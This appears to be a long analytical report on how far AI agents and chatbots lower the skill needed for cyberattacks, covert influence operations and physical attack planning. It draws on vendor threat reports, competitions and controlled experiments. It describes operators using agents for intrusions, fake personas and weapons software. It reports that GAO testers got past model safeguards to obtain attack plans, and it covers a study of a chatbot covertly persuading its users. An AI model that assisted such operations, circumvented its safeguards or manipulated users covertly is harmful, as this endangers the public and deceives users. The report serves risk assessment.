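Some of Talos's own cases fit its conclusion less well. A Chinese-speaking operator usually gave an agent only a goal or an occasional hint. The agent carried out more than 4,200 actions and found a way to view recordings from surveillance cameras without an account, but it failed when the operator asked it to take over a server. The attacker in the OALABS logs also left most of the method to agents and still broke into at least 14 companies.

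Talos doesn't say how many logs it read or how it graded skill. It also seems to have judged both skill and success from the same material, so a clumsy tool may have counted as evidence of both an unskilled user and a poor result. That would make the link between skill and success look stronger than it is. The case studies are more convincing than the general claim, because they show how a lack of knowledge stopped people getting further.

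### Competitions between people and agents

Security competitions have clear results, which makes it easier to compare people who use AI with people who don't. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that directed AI agents with 958 that worked without them.

| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human-only teams |
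|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | About 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | About 4.1 times |

If these figures reflect skill, agents help weaker teams solve challenges they would otherwise fail, and help stronger teams solve challenges faster. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

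There are good reasons to doubt that the figures reflect skill. Hack The Box ranked teams by their results in the event rather than what they knew beforehand, so a team of beginners with an excellent agent would have counted as elite. The top 5% of AI teams consisted of only six teams. The solve-rate advantage also had to shrink near the top, because a group that already solves half the challenges can at most double its score.

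The overall figure of 3.2 also depends partly on who took part. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Teams also chose whether to use agents, and the keener teams may have been more likely to use them. Hack The Box sells security training and advises its readers to invest in more of it, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that skilled people remain valuable.

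*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* followed 41 players who had an AI assistant for 24 hours during a university competition. The researchers also gave the same 17 challenges to agents that used the same models without human help. The best of twelve combinations of agent and model scored 4,900 out of 7,700 points, enough for second place. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100.

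The researchers conclude that many players held the AI back by prompting it badly and leaving out information it needed. Players with a lot of AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. Some beginners repeatedly pasted in the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. Players mostly carried messages between the assistant and the computer. They almost never rejected a command it suggested, and typically came back with the output in 23 seconds.

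The comparison wasn't quite fair to the players, though. The agents could run commands directly and had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the 4,900 points came from the best of twelve set-ups. So some of the gap comes from people having to work more slowly, not from bad prompts. The gap also depended on the model, as the winning agent scored only 1,100 with the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.

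Then the agent's developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and guided it when it got stuck. It solved two more, raising its score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. In one of them, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, on a computer without one. A person with experience of such puzzles told it to study the program's code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested where else to look. A few hints helped more than hours of extra work by the agent. But no beginner tried to give similar help, so it is unclear how much expertise the hints required. The agent might also have succeeded on another attempt without hints.

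Experience with AI seemed to make up for some missing security knowledge. Of the players with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% achieved middling or high scores, while 85% of those who lacked both solved one challenge or none. The researchers measured AI experience by asking players how many security challenges they had solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had already practised the kind of task they were about to face. The finding that players with security knowledge but no AI experience did poorly is based on only three people.

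*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single novice, who was also one of the two researchers. She was a computer science student with no hacking experience but about six years of work in IT. Using an agent framework with older Claude models, she solved four of the five challenges from an Austrian competition. The researchers compared her with 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges and answered a survey.

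On the four challenges she solved, she made roughly two to four times as many attempts as the average respondent, though each attempt was usually quicker. She was faster than average on two of them. Another took her seven hours, against an average of less than two, because the framework couldn't use a tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. Someone without her IT background might have got stuck there. She gave up on the fifth challenge after ten hours and 20 attempts. One person's results can't show how beginners do in general, and the comparison relies on what a few volunteers remembered about each challenge.

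### Can both findings be right?

Agents may raise the minimum that anyone can achieve while still giving skilled people better and faster results. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the user notices and corrects a share c of its mistakes. If the task has n steps and each must succeed, the chance of finishing is:

(p + (1 − p) × c)^n

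Suppose a beginner corrects 10% of the agent's mistakes and an expert corrects 80%.

| Task (invented figures) | Beginner finishes | Expert finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, agent gets 90% right | 15% | 67% |
| 20 steps, agent gets 99% right | 83% | 96% |
| 200 steps, agent gets 99% right | 16% | 67% |

With a better agent, beginners do nearly as well as experts on the 20-step task, because there are few mistakes left for the expert to correct. On a task ten times as long, the difference between them is as large as it was with the weaker agent. Anthropic could therefore see beginners taking on work that only experts used to do, while Talos saw experts getting much further than beginners with the same models.

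Recovery from errors is the part of this explanation with the best evidence. The bulk-mail operator and the developers who guided the agent knew enough to see what was wrong, while the beginner with the flooding tool did not. These are only a few cases, but the reason for the difference is visible in each.

The claim that beginners gain the most in what they can complete has weaker support. The Hack The Box results and RAND's chatbot trial both suggest this, but RAND's differences were not statistically significant, and Hack The Box did not measure skill in advance.

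It is unclear whether skilled people gain more speed. They seem to gain more in the Hack The Box data, but in RAND's trial the novices' speed improved more than the technical participants', though again not significantly. Agents and chatbots may differ here, since an expert can leave several agents working at once but has to read a chatbot's answers one at a time.

A higher minimum would also explain Anthropic's stronger claim in September that investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to judge who is behind it. If beginners can produce polished work, polish stops being a useful clue, even if experts still achieve more. CyberScoop went further, reporting that AI had "removed the skill advantage" of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. That doesn't follow, and several people in Anthropic's September cases had real technical training.

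How much the user's skill still matters will depend on the model and the target. The competitions used models from 2025 or earlier, which often needed human help when they got stuck. OpenAI models took over AISI's Zero Energy network without help, so an expert user could have added little except perhaps speed. Against a similar target with nobody defending it, a beginner with an equally capable and unrestricted agent might now do almost as well as a professional.

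Real defenders could widen the gap again. Players in a competition can fail as often as they like, and the Austrian student needed 19 attempts at a challenge that took others about four. Inside a company's network, any of the roughly 15 extra attempts could have set off an alarm.

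## How much skill does an influence operation run with AI need?

An influence operation needs very little skill to produce convincing content with AI, but it still needs people, money or an existing outlet to reach an audience. An influence operation is a covert attempt to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. It involves writing, translating, running fake personas, reaching an audience and changing minds. AI has made writing and translation easy, and personas much easier to run. Reaching an audience has changed least, and an operation has to do that before it can change anyone's mind.

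### Writing, translation and personas

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a single person in Kenya who had Claude produce political posts in batches of 50 and make them look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. This person also used the method to advertise shops. Another person working alone, in Bangladesh, ran a program that generated at least 1,500 fabricated headlines and 300 false stories, with little supervision once it was set up. Neither needed to write well, but they did need to know what they wanted to say. The Kenyan operator had decided on the political message before opening Claude.

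Translation used to require someone fluent in the target language, ideally a native speaker. A French advertising agency in the same report published articles in about 20 languages. An operator aligned with the Chinese government who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria over several days and recruit them as informants on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator also offered money, so the messages weren't the only inducement.

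Personas are harder because each one has to stay consistent and respond to other people, which used to take many employees. An agent can keep a persona's history in memory files and read it before writing. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform that managed about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. That replaced a lot of programming and clerical work, but the company still had to obtain the accounts and keep social media companies from closing them.

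Several of the operators in Anthropic's report were professionals. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who presumably already knew how to write propaganda. AI mostly helps professionals produce more, since one person can do the work of several.

### More content, same audience

Anthropic rates eight of the report's nine influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further.

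| Operation | People and resources | Volume | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan domestic politics | One person | Batches of 50 posts | Category One |
| Political content for paying clients on six continents | A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, plus more than 320 X accounts | Category Two |
| Malaysian elections | A technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Category Two |
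| Iranian opposition | At least four employees of the movement's media outlets | Networks of Instagram accounts, total not given | Category Two |
| Bangladeshi opposition politics | One person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Category Three |
| Iranian state propaganda | Three institutions, one of which used dozens of activists | Content in at least six languages | Category Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, with money for a network | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Category Three |
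| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A Russian coordinator and a staffed radio station | Daily broadcasts and posts | Category Four |
| Russian state media | Four people supplying professional newsrooms | Total unknown | No category given; from about 2,000 views of one post to a live broadcast |

The amount of content an operation publishes is a poor guide to how many people it reaches. The French agency published thousands of articles that drew little visible engagement, while the operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station and reached people every day. Anthropic found that most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement, and that operations reached their largest real audiences through state media.

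The ratings are rough because the scale measures how far content spread, not how many people saw it. The Bangladeshi operator was rated Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. Anthropic also loses sight of an operation once the content leaves Claude. It shut down several operations before they could build an audience, and some of them might otherwise have grown.

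Operators have their own reasons to exaggerate. The Malaysian platform could generate artificial views, and someone requested a million of them for the prime minister's account. A client looking at the dashboard might have mistaken artificial views for popularity.

### The Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026

Two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) reached further than most, and both relied on other people's credibility. The Russian operation used an invented person to run a supposed research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

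The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, though faked material made up only a minority of their work with AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials had to rebut some of the resulting claims.

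The operators' biggest success needed hardly any AI. They said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

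That rating is based on a politician's reaction, not on a large audience or a change in public opinion. OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit, when reporting to their bosses, for events they had nothing to do with, and it warned against taking their claims of impact at face value.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict, and pitched the articles to editors. Nearly 100 of them appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though few may have read any given article. Another was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review.

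AI probably did replace some skill. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, and that they would have struggled much more a few years ago. Someone still had to find outlets that would accept an unknown writer and maintain relationships with their editors. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a company for hire, but couldn't identify the company.

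The Iranians also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The same operators used the same AI for both, so the difference is probably due in large part to the outlets that published the articles, which already had readers.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and finds that those that get material into real media tend to spread further than those that depend on fake accounts. A fake front doesn't guarantee an audience, though. An earlier Russian operation created a fake institute with its own "sovereignty" index. The Council on Foreign Relations found that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI judged that the campaign still reached relatively small audiences.

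In remarks published by Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said AI helped operators write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, which was distribution. Models have improved enormously since then, but his observation still holds. A state with ample AI may still employ many people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one Chinese law-enforcement effort as "resource-intensive".

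### Persuasion in paid experiments

AI can be very persuasive once someone is willing to talk to it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and had AI models talk to them about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted about something neutral. To sign, people had to enter their real name and email address on a separate website.

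This effect didn't depend much on an expert choosing the right approach. In the second experiment, all eight persuasion strategies tested raised signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 points. In the first, models given one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts had an effect of 13 points, about the same as the 12 points for models told to concentrate on information.

Changing opinions took more care. The information prompt moved support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, a modest shift, against 0.07 for the random prompts. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had also linked persuasion to how many factual claims a model makes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An operator who wants to change minds may therefore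 need to know what works, while one who wants people to act on their existing beliefs needs little of that knowledge.

In other experiments, discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), conversations with AI also shifted voters' preferences between candidates. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants in their experiments for their attention, and they suggest that the main bottleneck for anyone trying this in the real world may be getting people to engage rather than rhetorical technique.

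### Persuasion when people can talk about something else

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion without that captive attention. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

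| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a specific proposal | 1 percentage point, not significant | 21 percentage points |

In a separate paid experiment, both models behind the chatbot moved opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in a single conversation, so their ability to persuade wasn't the problem. But in ordinary use, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the stealth group had encountered it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% never encountered it.

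Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being assigned to the stealth group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share estimates the effect on those who received one because of the experiment:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing mention is much weaker than a proper argument, and the stealth conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

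The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterward, while many stealth messages were weeks old. People who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours shifted their views by 0.099 standard deviations, though this group wasn't chosen at random. Fading can't explain the whole difference, because about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks in a side experiment on views of social media.

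Even with this restrained approach, people in the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An operator who argued harder might persuade more people per conversation but would be easier to notice.

Velez and colleagues tested what a chatbot company could do to its own users. An outsider with fake accounts faces a different problem. The company already has an audience that trusts its product. The outsider starts without an audience or its trust, but can look for people who are already arguing about politics. This is an advantage because few people bring up politics with a chatbot. In the last week of September 2026, weeks before the US midterms, elections and voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude.

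Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the strangers an agent contacts agree to a real political conversation, and that each conversation has the full 21-point effect from the experiment. The effect across everyone contacted is then:

0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021, or 0.21 percentage points.

About 21 in 10,000 people would change sides, or 2,100 in a million, which could decide a close local election if they all lived in the area voting. An agent makes it easy to write to a million people, so the operation is limited by how many messages its fake accounts can send before platforms shut them down. Nobody has published a trial that measures this, and strangers might be much harder to persuade than paid volunteers.

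### One person with many personas

Researchers who warn about "AI swarms" think persuasion experiments miss the larger danger. A swarm is a group of AI personas that coordinate with each other, remember what they have said and adapt to how people respond. Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to spot because they posted the same text. A swarm could express the same view in hundreds of different voices, and the view's apparent popularity might influence even people who would never argue with a chatbot. If agents handle the coordination, one person could run the whole operation.

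Parts of such a swarm already exist. Members of the Iranian opposition operation shared an agent platform whose memory files held approved sources, lists of banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the platform could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. These similarities helped Anthropic spot the coordination, and a more capable swarm might avoid them.

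An influence operation run with AI would still need an audience. New accounts have no followers, and fake accounts that mostly amplify each other look like a crowd only to people who happen to see them. OpenAI rated one Chinese-origin campaign Category One because it stayed on a single platform, and most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

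That reply may not always be right, because audiences build up slowly and an agent can run an account for a year at little cost. Most of the published cases are too recent, or ended too early, to show whether an account run that long gains an audience.

### Recruiting extremists

Extremist recruitment is a more plausible job for a lone operator because it doesn't need a mass audience. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026), a paper from RSIS in Singapore, argues that recruiters have always been short of labour. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State, built a following on Facebook and Telegram through personal charm and claims to religious authority, but one man can keep up only so many relationships with followers. Yeo fears that agents could find vulnerable people, approach them through invented personas and hold personal conversations with all of them at once.

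Yeo acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that anyone has used chatbots to radicalise people in an organised way. The cases he cites involve people who already held extremist beliefs, which the chatbots seem to have reinforced. Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot that encouraged him, and Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots.

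This loosely resembles the petition result, where AI was best at getting people to act on views they already held. But joining a violent movement is a far bigger and riskier step than signing an online petition, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how often an agent would succeed. A recruiter may also be satisfied with two or three people out of thousands, a success rate too low for most experiments to detect.

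Yeo considers making credible first contact the unsolved part. A recruit has to believe that a stranger is real and worth talking to, and the agent needs accounts on platforms that try to remove it. He therefore recommends banning AI agents from contacting people unprompted and requiring platforms to link online personas to a human being.

The Iranian opposition operation avoided the problem of first contact by having its agent talk to people who already trusted a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows didn't realise that an AI was involved. This is the closest published case to the recruiter that Yeo describes. But the activist had earned his contacts' trust himself, and the operation had media staff, managers and an approval committee.

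## How far has AI helped people plan physical attacks?

In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, attackers used chatbots to look things up, write manifestos or work on a plan, but nobody has shown that AI gave any of them an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Most used methods that had never required much skill. In organised weapons programmes, however, agents have begun to do the work of software engineers.

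### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025, a highly decorated American soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died, seven people had minor injuries and the hotel suffered little damage. Police said he had used ChatGPT and other AI tools for research, according to AP's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The technology news site The Decoder reports that the sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer", and that OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided only public information. Both could be right, because the use of AI in such an attack was new to the police, whether or not the information was hard to find. There is no sign that AI made the attack more effective, and because the attacker was a trained soldier, the case is weak evidence of how much AI helps untrained people.

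The case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, has gone furthest in the courts. Prosecutors have put more than 200 AI messages into evidence, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). State authorities say ChatGPT gave the attacker practical information for planning the shooting, and a victim's widow is suing OpenAI (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI denies responsibility and again says the information was public (The Decoder, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*).

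Florida's officials evidently think the AI's help may have mattered, but no court has ruled on this. WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* reports that the murder trial has moved from October 2026 to June 2027. The verdict may not settle the question, because the jury has to decide whether the accused is guilty. The widow's lawsuit is more likely to test whether he could have found the same things with a search engine.

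Other cases are less clear. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates after months of using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to an analysis cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A Deutsche Welle report, *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), mentions only the manifesto. Only help with the plan could have made the attack easier to carry out. In February 2026, a shooting killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The family of a wounded child is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the 18-year-old attacker.

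Some uses of AI seem to have had no practical value. A man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California in 2025 had used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and to ask a legal question. His case still appears in accounts of attacks that involved AI.

OpenAI is probably right that the information was public in most of these cases, but the chatbot could still have made a difference. Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, told Deutsche Welle that a determined person can find most information anyway, but that AI changes how quickly, easily and completely they find it. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions. To show that its help was material, investigators would need evidence that the attacker relied on a particular answer and would have struggled to get it elsewhere. Chat logs can sometimes show that the attacker relied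 on an answer, but they rarely show how hard it would have been to find elsewhere.

### What extremist groups do with AI

Researchers who keep a database of plots saw a "notable rise" in 2025 in cases where extremists used AI to prepare attacks. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) found that plotters used AI to learn, to picture what they intended to do and to get personal guidance on their plans.

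A rise like this could happen even if AI helped nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police uncover 100 plots every year and that the share of plotters who use chatbots rises from 10% to 40% because more people use chatbots in general. The number of cases involving AI would quadruple while the number of plots stayed the same. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher at RSIS in Singapore, told Deutsche Welle that we will probably see many more attacks that involve AI, but that he doesn't think we can say there will be many more attacks because of it.

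According to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*, Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, thought AI could help terrorists prepare attacks, but his 2025 report called the threat "purely theoretical" without more evidence that they were using it in practice. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, described terrorists' adoption of AI as relatively slow and mostly aimed at improving what groups already did. The US House of Representatives passed a bill on assessing the terrorism risk from generative AI in November 2025. Its sponsor, August Pfluger, has written in a letter published by Capitol Releases that the challenges of countering such threats "are not well understood".

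*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) makes the most developed sceptical argument. It considers what a technology offers terrorists in capability, availability and effect. AI is readily available because it is cheap and easy to use. The paper finds that AI makes research and reconnaissance more efficient but doesn't make new kinds of planning possible. Terrorists have usually been quick to adopt new ways of communicating but conservative about weapons, preferring whatever is cheap, reliable and close to hand. Their preference for reliability may make AI less appealing, because it sometimes invents facts.

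Broekaert and Clarke argue that analysts of earlier technologies were wrong to assume that any new tactic a technology allowed would transform terrorism, although social media did help extremists recruit.

However, evidence of an effect is limited partly because there has been little research. Glazzard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 28 suitable studies of AI and terrorism. Only one addressed whether better access to information helps terrorists, and only in passing.

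In July 2026, soon after their article appeared, Cambridge University released interviews in which members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, described using several leading chatbots to plan attacks, work on weapons and improve their security. The article had cited an unpublished paper by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who thought jihadists in particular did not seem to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. It is now hard to maintain that they don't use it for operations. But the interviews are the members' own account and don't show that the group's attacks became more effective. Boko Haram had also been fighting for more than a decade before these chatbots existed, so its members are not beginners.

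### Why skill is only one barrier

Most people who know how to hurt others never do it. An attacker also needs a motive, a willingness to die or go to prison, the physical means and enough time to prepare without anyone noticing. A knife attack takes almost no technical skill, so reducing the skill required would change very little. Glazzard and colleagues point out that terrorists were attacking people with knives and vehicles while political leaders were warning about weapons of mass destruction.

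Skill matters more for complicated attacks, but people need more than knowledge to acquire it. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. The laboratory trial in biology found a similar gap between getting advice and completing practical work.

AI might still lower the other barriers. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told Deutsche Welle that a chatbot can validate someone's grievances and encourage them towards something they already believe. This could make an attack more likely without teaching the attacker anything. In a December 2026 letter, 21 American prosecutors called the use of chatbots to facilitate shootings a "growing threat", partly because chatbots can reinforce violent impulses. But two of the letter's three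 examples were suicides, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), so it is better evidence of danger to vulnerable users than of a growing number of attacks on others.

Using AI can also make an attack riskier for the attacker, as the messages in the Florida case show.

### Agents in weapons programmes

Anthropic's September 2026 report has the clearest evidence on agents and physical weapons. It describes six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to design or build weapons systems, mainly the software. The other two involved buying goods for Russian defence customers and gathering public information about a foreign weapon.

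None of these people fits the description of a low-skill actor. Those in the four development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, but they lacked software, or the staff and time to write it.

A group in northern Yemen came closest to a working weapon. It used Claude Code instead of human software engineers to work on a guided rocket, and divided the work among several copies of the agent, as the head of a small engineering team might. The group test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and by the time the company banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

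In one of the Russian cases, a small team that was probably freelance worked on software for a swarm of armed drones. They tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. The team claimed to have government funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Many of the other tasks were closer to office work. One person in China used Claude to write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and to criticise each draft. A procurement manager in Moscow had browser agents compare suppliers' prices.

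These cases suggest that an agent can replace some of the programmers and office staff in a weapons programme. They don't show that it can replace the people who build and test the hardware, or that it would enable someone without a programme to start one. The cases come from one company's records, so they have the same bias towards notable operations as its hacking cases.

Anthropic has since developed tests of how well models can engineer conventional weapons and work out people's locations from fragments of information. It reports that models have improved consistently on these simulated tasks. The Yemeni group also ran simulations, but its one known field test seems to have failed, so higher scores don't necessarily lead to working weapons.

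Chatbots seem to have added little to attack planning, but these cases are weak evidence of how much agents could help an attacker. An agent could do the research itself, keep a record of the project for weeks and write any software it needed. In RAND's hacking work, an agent later solved the hard challenges that almost everyone with a chatbot had failed.

Physical attacks also require somebody to act away from the screen, so the hacking result doesn't apply directly. How much an agent can help depends on how much of the attack is software, which is almost none of it for a stabbing and a great deal for a guided weapon. For now, agents probably help people who already have workshops and engineers more than they help someone acting alone.

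### Tests in place of trials

Controlled trials of attack planning are scarce because researchers can't let anyone carry out the plan. In a hacking trial, volunteers can break into a practice network to show that their attack works. There is no equivalent for a mass killing, so the weapons-related trials had non-experts write hypothetical plans. A good plan would also be dangerous to keep or publish. Real attacks are too rare and too varied to make up for the missing trials.

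Instead, assessors usually pose as attackers and judge what the AI gives them.

| Testers | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | Posed as 13-year-old boys with 10 chatbots | Eight chatbots helped in more than half of their responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models | 32% of requests produced usable information |
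| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Sought attack plans from four leading platforms | All four produced plans that GAO judged feasible |

AFP reported the first result in a March 2026 story carried by GMA News, and Deutsche Welle reported the second. The 32% is a share of requests, although *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* begins by suggesting that about a third of chatbots might help extremists. Neither test shows whether a person could have used the answers to do anything.

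GAO, which investigates for Congress, went further by checking the plans it obtained. Its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, says that investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and had a plan from each in under 12 hours. They then checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting sites. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another left out a physical obstacle. GAO still considered the plans viable, but a less careful user might not have found such errors until it was too late to correct them.

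In every GAO test, the platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them each time. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. Its investigators were professionals with a reason to persist, and a beginner might have given up or lost the account. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system.

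According to GAO, the information in the plans wasn't new, but the platforms put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. If that is right, the time saved could matter most to someone who would lose interest during months of preparation. GAO tested the platforms but didn't compare people who had AI with people who didn't, so the time saved is a judgement rather than a measurement.

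## What else does a low-skill actor need, and can AI companies withhold it?

Someone without expertise who wants to use an agent for harm still needs access to a capable model, a scaffold to run it in, money for computation and a way to carry on after being caught. AI companies control only the first, and only for their own models. They can probably keep their best models away from most low-skill actors for several months, until another developer publishes an open-weight model that is about as good.

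### Scaffolds, money and staying in operation

In 2025, building a scaffold that could run most of an attack required experts. The Chinese state-linked group that targeted about 30 organisations built its own, and Guru and colleagues concluded that this set the group apart. They gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers they rated medium risk.

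A low-skill actor can now skip that work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that anyone can download public frameworks that reproduce much of the group's scaffold. The change was quick: in February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a tool whose sellers claimed it could run autonomous agents, but Google had seen no evidence of anyone using it that way. By August, researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

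A downloaded scaffold may work less well than the group's own. The operator also has to connect it to a model, find a computer to run it on and keep it hidden. Several attackers in the known cases failed to hide theirs. But many operations don't need a special scaffold. RAND's researchers solved their challenges with an ordinary commercial coding agent, which comes with its own.

Money is a small obstacle for someone attacking a few targets, since even the strongest models took over a practice network for a few hundred dollars. It matters more to someone who wants to attack thousands of companies. Open-weight models can cost less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that a long run on a practice network cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The same run cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which got equally far.

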